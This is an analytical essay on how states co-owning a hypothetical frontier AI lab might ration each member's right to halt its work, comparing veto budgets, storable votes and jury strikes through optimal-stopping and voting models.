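# Limiting how often a member may halt a shared AI lab: veto budgets, storable votes and peremptory challenges

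## Halting a shared AI lab and three ways to ration the right

A joint AI lab is a developer of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, that several states own and govern together. No such lab exists. States that founded one would have to decide who may stop its work. One option is a halt right, which lets any single member halt a training run or a deployment for a fixed time without the others' consent. The right protects a state that its partners could outvote, but it also lets that state stall the lab for its own ends. One safeguard is a veto budget, a fixed number of halts that each member may call per period. Nobody has tested how states would behave under a veto budget at an AI lab, but courts, sports and voting experiments have rationed similar powers.

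The case for a joint lab rests mostly on objections to the alternatives, which are regulated private firms or one government building advanced AI alone. *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) compares a shared facility with a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do nearly all the work people do). It uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where biologists handle the deadliest pathogens, as a precedent for the facility's governance. Governments have so far asked for something weaker. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The following month, about 400 scientists asked for a body to set containment standards and keep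 a registry of security incidents (Report, *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, 2026). Such bodies would oversee labs that belong to others, whereas the members of a joint lab would be halting a project they own and fund.

### The Forethought plan and its kill switches

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) offers a much more detailed plan, with a plain-English draft treaty attached. Its author calls the research note work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong, but it is specific enough to test ideas against. The nine founding members would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the supply of advanced chips. Members would fund the project, contract development out to one or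 more companies, and ban frontier training runs outside it.

Votes would follow ownership. The US would hold 52%, the other eight founders would hold a combined 15%, and countries that agree to stop training frontier models would hold 10%. Later investors could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but companies among them would get no vote.

| Matter | Rule | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions | Simple majority of votes | The US alone |
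| Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | Two-thirds of votes, plus two-thirds of the founding members | The US alone, any four founders, or any group with more than a third of the votes |
| Decrypting the model weights | Two-thirds of the founding members | Any four founders |
| Using the data-centre kill switches | Leaders of every founding member have access; no further rule | Unclear |

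The lopsidedness is deliberate, since the core idea of Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) is to give other countries real influence over a small number of decisions and let the US run the rest from day to day. Pausing is not on the list of major decisions, and everyone else together holds at most 48% of the vote, so the US alone would decide whether to stop a training run already under way. The draft treaty weakens the allies further by dropping the requirement that two-thirds of the founders agree. It also counts enforcement of the agreement as a major decision, so the US could vote down any action against itself.

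The plan puts half of the project's data centres in the US and the rest in other founding countries, with kill switches that the leadership of every founding member can reach. The switches are meant to guard against defection by the US, for example if it took full control of the data centres once AGI existed. Forethought does not say whether one member may use a switch alone, and sets no limit on how often anyone may use one. The draft treaty does not include the switches. By contrast, the plan specifies that each founder holds a part of the weights and that six of the nine must agree to decrypt them. A switch that needed American consent would be useless against American defection, so the rule cannot require unanimity, but anything from one founder acting alone to all eight allies acting together would fit the text.

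A milder variant, which the US might find easier to accept, would give each founder a fraction of the chips and the power to destroy its own share whenever it believed that others were breaking the agreement. A member could plainly act alone, but only once, and it would lose its own investment by doing so. A halt right is less drastic than either of these powers because work resumes when the halt ends, and for the same reason a member might use it often.

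Members would want a right to halt the lab partly because weighted voting, which makes the project attractive to the US, leaves everyone else exposed. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes the usual trade-off between unanimity and weighted voting. Unanimity protects each state from exploitation and makes it easier to get states to join, but it slows decisions. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but raises the risk for weak ones. A halt right is a compromise between these rules, since the majority still governs and a small member can interrupt the lab's work but not forbid it.

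Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network and the model for the plan, had a compromise of this sort in its early years. Important matters needed the votes of the US plus another 12.5%, which meant some European support. After 60 days the extra requirement fell to 8.5%, which the US could reach without any European country. The Europeans, acting together, could in effect delay a decision by two months at most. Unlike a veto budget, this rule limited the length of each delay rather than the number of delays.

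### Needless halts and missed dangers

Any rule about stopping has to balance two errors: a member halting work without good cause, and nobody halting work that should have stopped. The law professor Oren Perez, in *The Law of Stop* (2026), illustrates both with the red button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. But because anyone may press the button and the steps stop at once, a person with no reason to press it can injure everyone on board.

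Needless halts and missed dangers both do more harm in a joint lab, and members would often disagree about which error they were facing. Under the Forethought plan, members give up frontier training elsewhere, so a needless halt would stop it for all of them while states outside the agreement carried on. That would use up some of the members' lead, which Forethought values because it gives them time to go slowly at the dangerous moments. A missed danger could lead to the release of a model that nobody can recall.

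A US order of June 2026 shows how hard it can be to place a halt in either category. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new models made by Anthropic, a US developer. The company could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but, as Perez recounts, disclosed no specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that no one had shown any harm. It restored full access on 1 July, after training a filter to block the bypass. A supporter of the order can say that the flaw was real, since Anthropic fixed it, while a critic can say that the fix did not require withdrawing the models for nineteen days. In a joint lab, such a dispute would be between states rather than between a government and a domestic company.

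There is some evidence that missed dangers are the more common error today. Perez had two language models code a set of AI incidents, and in roughly 80% of the 1,213 he retained, nobody stopped the system. But a collection of harms leaves out cases in which somebody stopped a system early enough to prevent harm, so it will overstate how rarely people intervene. It is also weak evidence about states, which have lawyers and standing delegations and are less likely than a bystander to leave a stop button unused.

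States with an unlimited power to block do use it. The UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any one country can stop a proposal, as often as it likes. In November 2026 nearly 100 countries wanted to adopt a binding treaty on autonomous weapons quickly. The US, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Opposing a treaty is legitimate and doesn't prove abuse, but the cancelled meetings are closer to what worries designers of a joint lab, because Russia gave up almost nothing by raising each objection.

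A strategic window is a period in which a halt would benefit the member calling it for reasons other than safety. The Forethought plan would create several. A member whose national company had lost the development contract might welcome a delay before the next award. A member might also get better terms by calling a halt just before a new stage of the share sale. One government might want to keep a rival from announcing a success before an election, or might trade the lifting of a halt for a concession on tariffs. In each case the member would cite safety, and the others would struggle to prove it had another motive, since real doubts about a frontier model are never hard to find. Lawyers use the term pretext for an acceptable reason given to hide an unacceptable one.

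### Three ways to ration a power

Under a veto budget, each member starts the period with the same small number of halts and loses one each time it calls a halt. A member can call a halt at any review point, such as the start of a large training run or the day before a deployment. Once it has used all its halts, it can only argue and vote. The budget limits how long any one member can stop the lab, but the members together may still be able to stop it for much of the year. If nine founders each had two halts a year and each halt lasted fourteen days, one founder could stop the lab for 28 days, and all nine could stop it for 252 days by taking turns.

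Storable votes come from economists' work on committees. Members vote on a series of decisions and may save a vote from one decision to use on a later one. The purpose is to let them express how much they care about a decision, as well as which side they are on. Under ordinary majority rule, a lukewarm majority always beats a passionate minority. With storable votes, the minority can save up votes and sometimes win on the matter it cares about most, but it has less influence on everything else.

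A peremptory challenge, or strike, lets a lawyer in US jury selection remove a prospective juror without giving a reason. Each side gets a limited number of strikes but can make any number of challenges for cause, which require a reason that the judge accepts, such as a juror's family tie to the defendant. Strikes have the longest record of the three devices, and lawyers have hidden their motives for some of them, removing jurors because of race and then giving another explanation.

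A storable vote only adds weight to one side, whereas a single halt or peremptory strike decides the matter alone. If a member tries to exploit a moment by using its saved votes, opponents who care as much can use theirs and win anyway. The other members of a lab cannot override a halt in this way, and the opposing lawyer cannot use a strike to put a struck juror back. Evidence from storable votes may therefore make saving look more benign than it would be in a lab where one member's halt binds everyone.

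Strikes are the closer match on that point. They also resemble halts in that a lawyer can remove a juror but cannot choose the replacement, just as a lab member can stop the lab's work but cannot direct it. But strikes are a poor match on timing. A lawyer uses them within one jury selection, against a pool of people who are mostly already in the room, whereas a lab member would have to save its halts for months against dangers that nobody has yet seen. Storable votes were designed for that problem, so each device helps where the other falls short.

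No published proposal for a joint AI lab appears to cap the number of halts a member may call. Forethought's papers describe kill switches but give no rule for their use. They also suggest a single one-month pause by the US when AI crosses defined capability thresholds, which no other member could call. Existing AI law offers little to borrow either. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments in the US, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven, none of which fully explains how to coordinate a stop or when work may resume. The discussion of veto budgets below is therefore inference from other settings, some of them very different from an AI lab.

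A cap could lead members to save their halts for the gravest dangers or for moments when a halt would give them a strategic advantage. Suppose that without a cap a member would call five halts in a year: three over moderate safety worries, one over a grave danger, and one because a two-week delay would help its own industry. If the cap is two and the member ranks the five by danger, it uses its halts on the grave danger and one moderate worry. The self-serving halt disappears, as the cap's designers hoped. If the member ranks them by its own advantage, it keeps the self-serving halt and has one left for the four safety cases, which arrive in an order it cannot foresee. The cap then cuts its safety halts from four to one without preventing the self-serving one.

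## When a member with few halts should use one

A member with one or two halts a year has to decide, each time it sees a danger, whether to use a halt or save it in case something worse comes up. A small model shows how to make that choice and how the choice affects the other members.

Suppose the lab holds four reviews a year, in January, April, July and October. At each review the member sees how severe the danger is, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst possible). Every value is equally likely, and the severity at one review does not help predict the severity at the next. If the member halts the work, it gains a score equal to the severity, which stands for the harm avoided. If it lets the work go ahead, it gains nothing and cannot change its mind later. The member in this model cares only about danger, but the arithmetic would be the same if it scored each review by its own strategic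 advantage.

Deciding when to use a single halt is a version of a problem that the mathematician Leo Moser studied in 1956. *Optimal Stopping for the Uniform Distribution* (2026) describes it as a classic problem in optimal stopping, the theory of when to stop waiting and take what is on offer.

### Working backwards from the last review

The member can work backwards from October. A saved halt has no use after that, so a member that still has one in October should use it, however small the danger. The average severity is 0.5, so in July, keeping the halt for October is worth 0.5. The member should therefore halt in July only if the severity is above 0.5.

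A halt held just before the July review is worth 0.625 on average. Half the time the severity is above 0.5, and the member halts and gains 0.75 on average. Otherwise it waits and gains 0.5 on average in October. In April, therefore, the member should halt only if the severity is above 0.625. The same calculation for April gives a threshold of 0.695 for January. In general, a halt that will be worth V after a review is worth (1 + V²)/2 before it.

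The option value of an unused halt is what it is worth because the member can still use it later. The threshold is the lowest severity at which a halt is worth using now. When the member has only one halt, the option value and the threshold are equal.

A member with two halts gives up less by using one, because it still has the other. Its threshold is the difference between what it can expect to gain later with two halts and with one. In April, a member that keeps both halts will use them in July and October and gain 1 on average, while a member with one halt left will gain 0.625. The member should therefore halt in April if doing so gains more than 0.375. In January, the expected later gains are 1.195 with two halts and 0.695 with one, so the threshold is 0.5.

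| Halts left | January | April | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.695 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Two | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | – |
| Three | 0.305 | 0 | – | – |

A dash marks a position that a member following the rule never reaches. A member that starts with two halts and uses one in January moves to the top row in April.

The rule holds beyond this example. *A Unified Approach for Solving Sequential Selection Problems* (Goldenshluger, Malinovsky and Zeevi, 2019) restates a 1972 theorem about assigning jobs that arrive one at a time to workers of different ability. The best policy is to sort each job by a set of cut-offs and send bigger jobs to better workers. A halt budget fits this if each review is a job that goes to a worker of value 1 when the member halts it and to a worker of value 0 when the member lets it through. Economists have found thresholds of the same kind for storable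 votes, and analysts have found them for baseball teams deciding when to challenge an umpire.

If a member with one halt follows the rule, it gains 0.742 a year on average. If it could see all four severities in January and pick the worst, it would gain 0.8, so not knowing the future reduces its gain by only 0.058.

### What each cap is worth once the others' costs count

A halt also delays the other members' work, which the model has so far left out. Suppose each halt does them a combined harm of 0.5. A halt then does more good than harm only if the severity is above 0.5. A member that halted in exactly those cases would halt twice a year on average, for a net gain of about 0.25 each time, or 0.5 a year.

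A member that ignores the others' costs and has no cap on its halts will halt at every review, because it gains from stopping any danger, however small. Over the year, the average severities and the costs each add up to 2, so the net gain is 0, the same as if nobody ever halted anything.

| Rule | Halts a year | Severity avoided | Cost to others | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 4 | 2.000 | 2.0 | 0 |
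| Cap of three | 3 | 1.742 | 1.5 | 0.242 |
| Cap of two | 2 | 1.320 | 1.0 | 0.320 |
| Cap of one | 1 | 0.742 | 0.5 | 0.242 |
| Halt only above 0.5 | 2 on average | 1.500 | 1.0 | 0.500 |

A cap of two is the best of these caps, but it achieves less than two-thirds of the possible gain. It produces as many halts on average as the ideal rule, so the whole loss comes from halting at the wrong reviews.

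Some of that loss comes from dangers the member can't stop. Each of the year's four dangers has an even chance of exceeding a severity of 0.5, the level above which it deserves a halt. In 5 years out of 16, at least three dangers exceed that level, and a member with two halts can stop only two of them. The rest of the loss comes from needless halts. In 11 years out of 32, the member uses at least one halt on a danger below 0.5.

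Needless halting accounts for more of the shortfall than the cap does. If the member gave full weight to the others' costs, the same cap of two would yield 0.426 a year. So about 0.11 of the 0.18 shortfall comes from the member ignoring those costs, and about 0.07 from the cap itself. A member that did weigh the costs would do even better with no cap, since it would follow the ideal rule. Under these assumptions, a veto budget is worth having only because members don't weigh the harm that a halt does to their partners.

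The best cap also depends heavily on how much the other members lose from each halt. The first halt is worth 0.742 to the member using it, the second 0.579, the third 0.421 and the fourth 0.258. The cap should allow only halts that are worth more to the member than the others lose. If the others lose 0.5 per halt, the best cap is two halts, and if they lose 0.4, it is three. If they lose less than 0.258, any cap does more harm than good. Nobody has an estimate of this loss for a joint AI lab, so its founders cannot use the model to choose a number for their treaty.

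### Rising stakes, clustered dangers and an unknown number of reviews

The model assumes that the stakes are no higher in October than in January, but they might rise at a lab that trains ever more capable models. The theorem that Goldenshluger and colleagues restate allows for this, since each review can have its own range of severities.

Suppose the range of severity runs from 0 to 1 in January, 0 to 2 in April, 0 to 3 in July and 0 to 4 in October. A member with one halt should then never use it in January or April, because keeping it for the second half of the year is worth 2.17 and no danger before July can be that severe. Even a member with two halts should never use one in January. If a halt still harms the others by 0.5, many of the dangers that the member lets through in January would have been worth stopping. A cap would thus remove most of the lab's protection early in each period,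 which is acceptable only if the early dangers really are small compared with the later ones.

Dangers may also cluster, so that one bad review makes another more likely. For example, a lab might discover that a whole family of models shares a flaw. Suppose that severities fall between 0 and 0.5 in half of all years and between 0.5 and 1 in the other half, and that the member can tell in January which kind of year it is. Over many years, each severity is still equally likely. But in a dangerous year, a member with one halt should let a January danger of 0.8 pass, because the member's threshold is 0.848. In a calm year, the January threshold is only 0.348, so the member should halt over a danger of 0.4.

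The other members need the reverse. At a cost of 0.5, no danger in a calm year deserves a halt and every danger in a dangerous year does, but the member uses the same number of halts in both. When dangers cluster like this, every cap is worth half as much, so a cap of two yields 0.160 instead of 0.320. A real member would learn only gradually which kind of year it was in, and dangers would rarely divide so neatly. Clustering should still make caps less valuable, because a fixed yearly number of halts cannot adjust to a bad year.

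A member may also not know how many reviews there will be. Goldenshluger and colleagues prove that it can then treat the number as fixed at its maximum if it multiplies the severity at each review by the chance that the review takes place. Later dangers therefore count for less, and the thresholds fall.

*Full information problem with random horizon* (Entwistle and Sofronov, 2025) works out the formulas for severities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If there could be one, two, three or four reviews, each number equally likely, the thresholds for using a single halt are 0.422, 0.354, 0.25 and 0 at successive reviews. The member is readier to halt at the first review than if it knew there would be exactly two, which would make its first threshold 0.5, because there may be no later review at which to use a saved halt.

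Suppose the number of reviews has no known maximum, and after each review there is always a three-in-four chance of another, which makes four reviews on average. The threshold for halting then stays constant instead of falling to zero, because no review is ever known to be the last. At every review, a member with one halt should use it if the danger exceeds 0.451, and a member with two should use one if it exceeds 0.295. Keeping the end of the period secret or random does worse in this model than announcing it. The best cap becomes three, which yields 0.280 a year, compared with 0.320 for a cap of two in a year of known length. Members who may lose their halts at any moment use them on smaller dangers throughout the period, and this does more harm than the rush to use them at the end of a year of known length.

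### Leftover halts and year-end spending

Because an unused halt expires, the threshold for using one in October is zero, so a member that still has a halt will use it however small the danger. A member that starts the year with one halt still has it in October in about 22% of years. In half of those years the October danger is below 0.5, and the member stops the lab over something too minor to justify it.

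The model implies that a member will use its later halts on less severe dangers, but not that it will halt more often. A member that starts with two halts has a probability of exactly one half of using one at each review, while the average severity of the dangers it halts falls from 0.75 in January to 0.5 in October.

Government budgets offer a test, since many also expire at the end of the year. In *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, Liebman and Mahoney (2017) used US federal purchasing data to study whether agencies rush to spend on poor projects before their money lapses. They compared spending in the last week of the fiscal year with the weekly average for the rest of the year, and the quality ratings of information technology projects bought at the end of the year with those of other such projects.

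Spending in the last week was 4.9 times the average of the other weeks, and made up almost 9% of the year's purchases. Late technology projects also had substantially lower quality ratings, as the model predicts, but the ratings cover only that kind of purchase. A late purchase can turn out badly for more than one reason. An agency might have lowered its standards because the money was about to expire, as in the model, or it might have bought something worthwhile but been too rushed to write a good contract. Only lower standards would carry over to halts, since calling a halt does not involve a contract.

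The surge continued in 2025. In *Pentagon Should Focus on Defense Priorities, not Lavish Dinners*, Open the Books, a conservative watchdog group that campaigns against government waste, counted $50.1 billion of Pentagon grants and contracts in the last five working days of September. The total for the month was $93.4 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *The Pentagon’s $93 Billion ‘Use It or Lose It’ September* (2026). By comparison, Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026) put the Pentagon's contracts for the whole fiscal year at $521 billion, or about $43 billion a month, excluding grants. The Open the Books count doesn't measure whether the money was well spent.

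The four-review model predicts worse halts at the end but not more of them, so something else must explain the rush of spending. One possibility is that agencies fear future cuts. The Fiscal Times notes that agencies that spend less than their budget may get a smaller one the next year. A veto budget written into a treaty would not shrink when a member left halts unused, so members would not have this motive unless they renegotiated the number and treated unused halts as proof that nobody needed them.

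Procrastination is another possible explanation for year-end spending. The usual explanation is precautionary saving, in which departments hold money back for emergencies and spend what is left when none has come. This is close to the reasoning in the model. But Baumann (2019), in *Putting It Off for Later*, found evidence against it in UK data and argued that procrastination fits better. In the working-paper version, Baumann reported that capital spending in the final month was 1.91 times the monthly average for the UK government and 3.06 times for Northern Ireland's. If departments are mostly putting off work, their year-end spending is weak evidence of how a state would treat an expiring halt. So the spending evidence gives some support to the claim that late uses of an expiring allowance are worse, but much less to the claim that option value is the reason.

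A member of a joint lab would also lose something from its own halts, because they would delay its work and reduce its partners' goodwill. Suppose this loss is 0.2 per halt. The October threshold rises from 0 to 0.2, but the January threshold rises only from 0.695 to 0.702. Even a modest loss would therefore prevent the most trivial halts at the end of the year without discouraging early ones much. Baumann proposes a similar deterrent for budgets, a tax on departmental spending that varies over the year, and finds in a calibrated model that it smooths spending and makes it more efficient.

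The members could also let unused halts carry over. Liebman and Mahoney analyse the gains from letting agencies keep unspent money for the following year, and the same idea can be added to the model. Suppose a member gets one halt a year for two years and can save the first year's halt. In October of the first year, it should halt only if the halt is worth more than 0.579 to it, because a second halt would add that much the next year. This threshold is above the loss of 0.5 that a halt imposes on the others, so the trivial October halts disappear in the first year. The net gain over the two years rises from 0.242 to 0.266 a year.

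However, if members got two halts a year and could save them without limit, a member that used none for three years could stop the lab at every review in the fourth.

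## Storable votes and linked decisions in theory

The member in the four-review model weighed its halts against future dangers but did not consider what its partners might do. Economists have studied how members respond to one another through storable votes, which members can save and later cast against each other.

In *Storable votes*, Casella (2005) proposes a voting rule with the European Central Bank's Governing Council in mind. Council members vote on interest rates for national economies with different needs. The rule gives each member one new vote per meeting, to cast or to store, and the side with more votes wins. The preferences of members who cast no votes break a tie, and a coin toss settles any tie that remains. Members cannot borrow votes from future meetings, partly because today's officials could then use up their successors' influence. The same risk would arise in a shared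 AI lab whose member governments change at elections.

### Two members and two meetings

The simplest case has two members and two meetings. At each meeting a member is as likely to be for a proposal as against it, with an intensity between 0 and 1. It scores its intensity if the decision goes its way and zero otherwise. Each member knows its own current preference but not its future one or the other member's. At the second meeting both members cast all their remaining votes, so the only choice is whether to cast or store the first vote.

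A member with more votes than the other always wins. A member with fewer votes wins only when the two agree, which happens half the time. With equal votes, a coin toss settles disagreements, so each member wins three times in four. Casting a vote at the first meeting therefore raises a member's chance of winning there by 1/4, from 1/2 to 3/4 if the other member also casts a vote, or from 3/4 to 1 if the other stores theirs. Storing the vote raises the member's chance at the second meeting by 1/4 for the same reason.

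So the member should cast its vote if it cares more about today's decision than it expects to care about the next one. The threshold is the average intensity, multiplied by a discount factor δ if the member values the second meeting less than the first. Casella writes this as 4δW, where W is the value of one meeting under ordinary voting, a quarter of the average intensity on her scale. If every intensity is equally likely and there is no discounting, the threshold is 1/2. A member with one halt and two reviews to go has the same threshold. This threshold is best whatever the other member does.

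The welfare result follows from the same probabilities. Let q be the chance that a member's intensity falls below the threshold. Under ordinary voting, the member wins with probability 3/4. With storable votes, it wins with probability 1/2 + q/4 when it feels weakly and stores its vote, and 3/4 + q/4 when it feels strongly and casts it. The average over both situations is still 3/4, so the member wins as often as before, but more of its wins come on decisions it feels strongly about.

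The expected gain is q(1 − q)/4 times the gap between the average strong intensity and the average weak one. It is positive for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, so members don't need to find the right one. With a threshold of 0 or 1, both members would act the same way at every intensity, which is ordinary voting. The second meeting adds nothing to the gain, because members cast all their remaining votes however little they care, and one member's extra wins are the other's extra losses.

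With a threshold of 1/2, storing votes raises a member's expected score over the two meetings from 0.750 to 0.781. A perfectly informed referee who always sided with the member who cared more would achieve 0.833. Storable votes thus reach about 94% of the best possible score, and ordinary voting reaches 90%. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2003) gives the same figures for a variant in which members have a regular vote at each meeting plus a stock of bonus votes.

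For two members, Casella proves that the gain from storable votes exists for any number of meetings. Members can get some of this gain with a crude rule of thumb. For example, a member with three votes can divide the intensity scale into four equal bands and cast zero, one, two or three votes depending on the band. This matters in practice because laboratory subjects rarely choose the theoretical thresholds.

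### Committees of three or more

Ordinary voting is easy to improve on in a committee of two because a coin toss settles so many of its decisions. A committee of three always has a majority, and ordinary voting achieves about 97% of the best possible score when intensities are evenly spread. In the two-meeting example, storable votes do worse than ordinary voting in committees of three or five and better in committees of any other size.

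Part of the loss comes from minorities that win when they shouldn't. Suppose members cast a vote only when their intensity is above 0.5. One member supports a proposal with an intensity of 0.6, and two others oppose it with an intensity of 0.4 each. The supporter votes and the opponents store their votes, so the proposal passes even though the opponents' combined intensity is 0.8.

The rest comes from the last meeting. If one member stored its first vote and the other two cast theirs, it now has two votes and they have one each. It can tie with the other two combined and win half the coin tosses, however little it cares about the issue. It gets its way with probability 7/8 and the others with probability 5/8 each, so the average falls from 0.75 to about 0.71.

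Casella's analysis suggests that the gains return if the committee is large enough, if there are many meetings, or if preferences are not too polarised, meaning that members feel mildly about most decisions and strongly about a few. Her later paper *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella 2011) gives an exact condition for a simpler scheme, in which each member has a regular vote on every proposal and a single bonus vote for the whole list. If there are T proposals and n members, with n odd, some light enough bonus vote is sure to raise welfare when a member's strongest intensity is on average more than T(n + 1)/(T(n − 1) + 2) times its mean intensity.

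For the nine founders in the Forethought plan, making four decisions a year, that ratio is 1.18. Evenly spread intensities give 1.6, so the committee would pass the test. It would fail only if members cared almost equally about every decision, which is conceivable at a lab where each new model is the most powerful yet.

### Labelling a fixed share of decisions as important

If a committee asked its members how much they cared about each decision, they would all claim to care a great deal. Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, published in *Econometrica* in 2007, solve this by requiring each member to call a fixed share of the decisions important. That share must match how often decisions really are important to the member. The committee then treats these claims as true.

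In a longer draft, Jackson and Sonnenschein (2004) work through a case with two members and two decisions. A member's intensity on each decision is either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and it must label one decision 2 and the other 1. If its intensities differ, it gains nothing by swapping the labels, because it would lose influence on the decision it cares about more and gain influence on the other. If they are the same, it picks at random. When the members disagree about a decision and one cares more, the member who cares less wins half the time under a simple vote with a coin toss. With the labels, this happens a quarter of the time.

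Suppose a member of a joint AI lab must call exactly two of four hazards severe each year, and each hazard has an even chance of being severe in the member's eyes, independently of the others. In 6 years out of 16, exactly two are severe and the member can label all four correctly. If three are severe, it must call one of them mild, and if only one is, it must call a mild one severe. On average it mislabels 0.75 hazards a year, or 19% of them. The share falls to 6% if it must call 20 of 40 hazards severe, and to 2% with 200 of 400.

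Jackson and Sonnenschein prove the general version. The share of forced lies shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of decisions, and there is always an equilibrium in which members are as truthful as the ration allows. A member that labels this way also gets close to its target score whatever the others do. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found an error in one of the paper's definitions and showed that the theorem still holds once they loosen a bound.

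The theorem needs many decisions, and a lab with four reviews a year would take ten years to produce 40. In the version that runs over time, members label each decision as it comes up, and a member that has used all its "severe" labels cannot use another until the sequence ends. Members also discount later decisions, which limits how many effectively count. States that expected the most important questions about AI to be settled within three years would in effect be linking about a dozen reviews.

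The rule also requires someone to know in advance how often hazards are severe. If the true rate is one in four but the treaty requires members to call half of all hazards severe, members will mislabel about a quarter of them, however many hazards there are. Storable votes require less information, because the designer needs only the number of members to choose a safe weight for the bonus vote.

Most importantly for a lab, members' labels are truthful only about how much they care. Suppose four hazards have true severities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, but halting over the third is worth 0.8 to a member because it would also delay a rival's announcement until after an election. The member will call the first and third hazards severe and the second mild. The theory treats this as an honest answer and counts the member's interest in the delay towards the committee's welfare, just as it would a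 safety concern. Storable votes work the same way. Both results therefore predict that members will save their influence for the moments that matter most to them, but give no reason to think those moments will be dangerous.

One response is to ration the decisions instead of the members' claims. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (2023) studies someone who must act on information that an interested party controls. Under a quota rule, the decision-maker fixes in advance how often it will take each action, then chooses as well as it can within those limits. Such rules are optimal in the paper's model even when the decision-maker is unsure what the other party wants. A lab's board could use one by committing to two halts a year and choosing the two reviews with the most worrying evidence. A member that exaggerated a hazard could then shift a halt from another review but not add one. But the board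 would decide when to halt, so this would replace the members' right to do so.

### Why a stored halt is stronger than a stored vote

The two-member example can be adapted to halts. Suppose work goes ahead unless somebody stops it, and each member has one halt to use over two reviews. Members are still equally likely to want the work to proceed or to stop, with evenly spread intensities. At the second review, a member that still has its halt will use it if it opposes the work at all. At the first, it does best to use the halt only if the intensity of its opposition is above 0.27, compared with a threshold of 0.5 for a stored vote. The threshold is lower because a stored halt is useful at the next review only if the member wants to stop the work, while a stored vote is useful whichever side the member is on.

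| Rule | Expected score per member | Share of the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 0.750 | 90.0% |
| Storable votes | 0.781 | 93.8% |
| One halt each | 0.755 | 90.7% |
| Unlimited halts | 0.750 | 90.0% |

Capping halts helps about a sixth as much as making votes storable. The cap makes members more selective, but it doesn't let the other side oppose a halt. If one member opposes the work with intensity 0.3 and its partner supports it with intensity 0.9, the first member's halt still stops the work. With storable votes, the first member would save its vote, the second would cast one, and the work would go ahead.

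Storable votes also compensate whoever loses. Casella notes that when a member casts extra votes at one meeting, the others have more influence at the rest. In her example, if one member casts its first vote and the other stores its own, the one that stored is certain to win the second decision. Under a veto budget, a partner that loses two weeks to a halt gets much less compensation. It faces one fewer possible halt later in the year, which helps if it wants the work to continue, but its own power to stop the lab does not grow.

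The difference in power between an extra vote and a halt should grow as members join, because an extra vote counts for less in a larger committee while a halt still overrides everyone else. If nine members had unlimited halts and each was equally likely to be for or against the work, the work would go ahead after only 1 review in 512. The real figure would be far higher, since states that had paid for a lab would want most of its work to proceed.

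Members' stakes at a lab are also unequal, but the model draws all intensities from the same range. Suppose a large funder's intensities run from 0 to 4 and a small member's from 0 to 1. Each compares today's decision with its own average, so the funder stores its vote at 1.9 and the small member casts at 0.6. The small member wins, though the decision matters about three times as much to the funder. Giving every member the same number of halts would produce a sharper version of this distortion between the US, with 52% of the Forethought project, and eight founders that share 15%.

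Members could also pool their power by trading votes. Casella compares storing votes with trading them, for three members and two meetings. Under trading, the buyer controls the first decision, the seller controls the second, and the third member has no say in either. Expected welfare was lower with trading than with storing for every distribution of preferences she tried. Two lab members could similarly promise to call halts on each other's behalf, giving each access to twice the cap when it mattered most.

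### Dangers that several members see at once

The voting models assume that each member's preferences are private and unrelated to the others'. But a failed safety test at a lab would worry several members at once, and one halt would protect them all, so each would prefer that another member use one of its halts.

Suppose that in January all the members see a danger of 0.8, and that a member with two halts values the halt it would use up at 0.5, as in the four-review model. A member that halts gains a net 0.3, while one that leaves it to a partner gains the full 0.8 if the partner acts. If the members cannot coordinate, there is an equilibrium in which each halts with just enough probability to leave the others indifferent between acting and waiting. In that equilibrium, nobody halts in 39% of cases with two members and 59% with nine. Delegations talk to each other and could agree to take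 turns, so the real risk is probably smaller. Still, the cap creates this problem, since members with unlimited halts would have no reason to wait for someone else.

Allies can also free-ride on each other with stored votes. Casella notes in her later paper that a member who reveals which side it is on may lead its supporters to save their bonus votes for other decisions. But several members can combine their votes on one decision, whereas a second halt on the same review adds nothing.

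Members who all want to avoid a catastrophe may disagree only because they have seen different evidence. The economist Thomas Piketty has argued that markets for votes do worse than simple majority voting in that situation, because the result doesn't reflect what people who abstain know. Casella asks whether the same objection applies to storable votes but doesn't settle the question. At a lab, the other members couldn't tell whether a member was saving its halt for later or its experts had found nothing wrong. The labelling mechanism has a related weakness when one member's information affects what a decision is worth to the others. Jackson and Sonnenschein say that an approximately truthful equilibrium still exists in that case, but there may be other equilibria that are far from truthful.

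A ration works worse when dangers cluster over time. Suppose that in half of all years every hazard is severe and in the other half none is. A member that must label exactly two of its four hazards severe each year will always mislabel two, which is no better than guessing. If it could instead label 20 of 40 hazards severe over ten such years, and see them all before choosing, it would still mislabel 12% on average, twice the share for independent hazards. Casella concedes that independence over time is a poor assumption even for interest rates.

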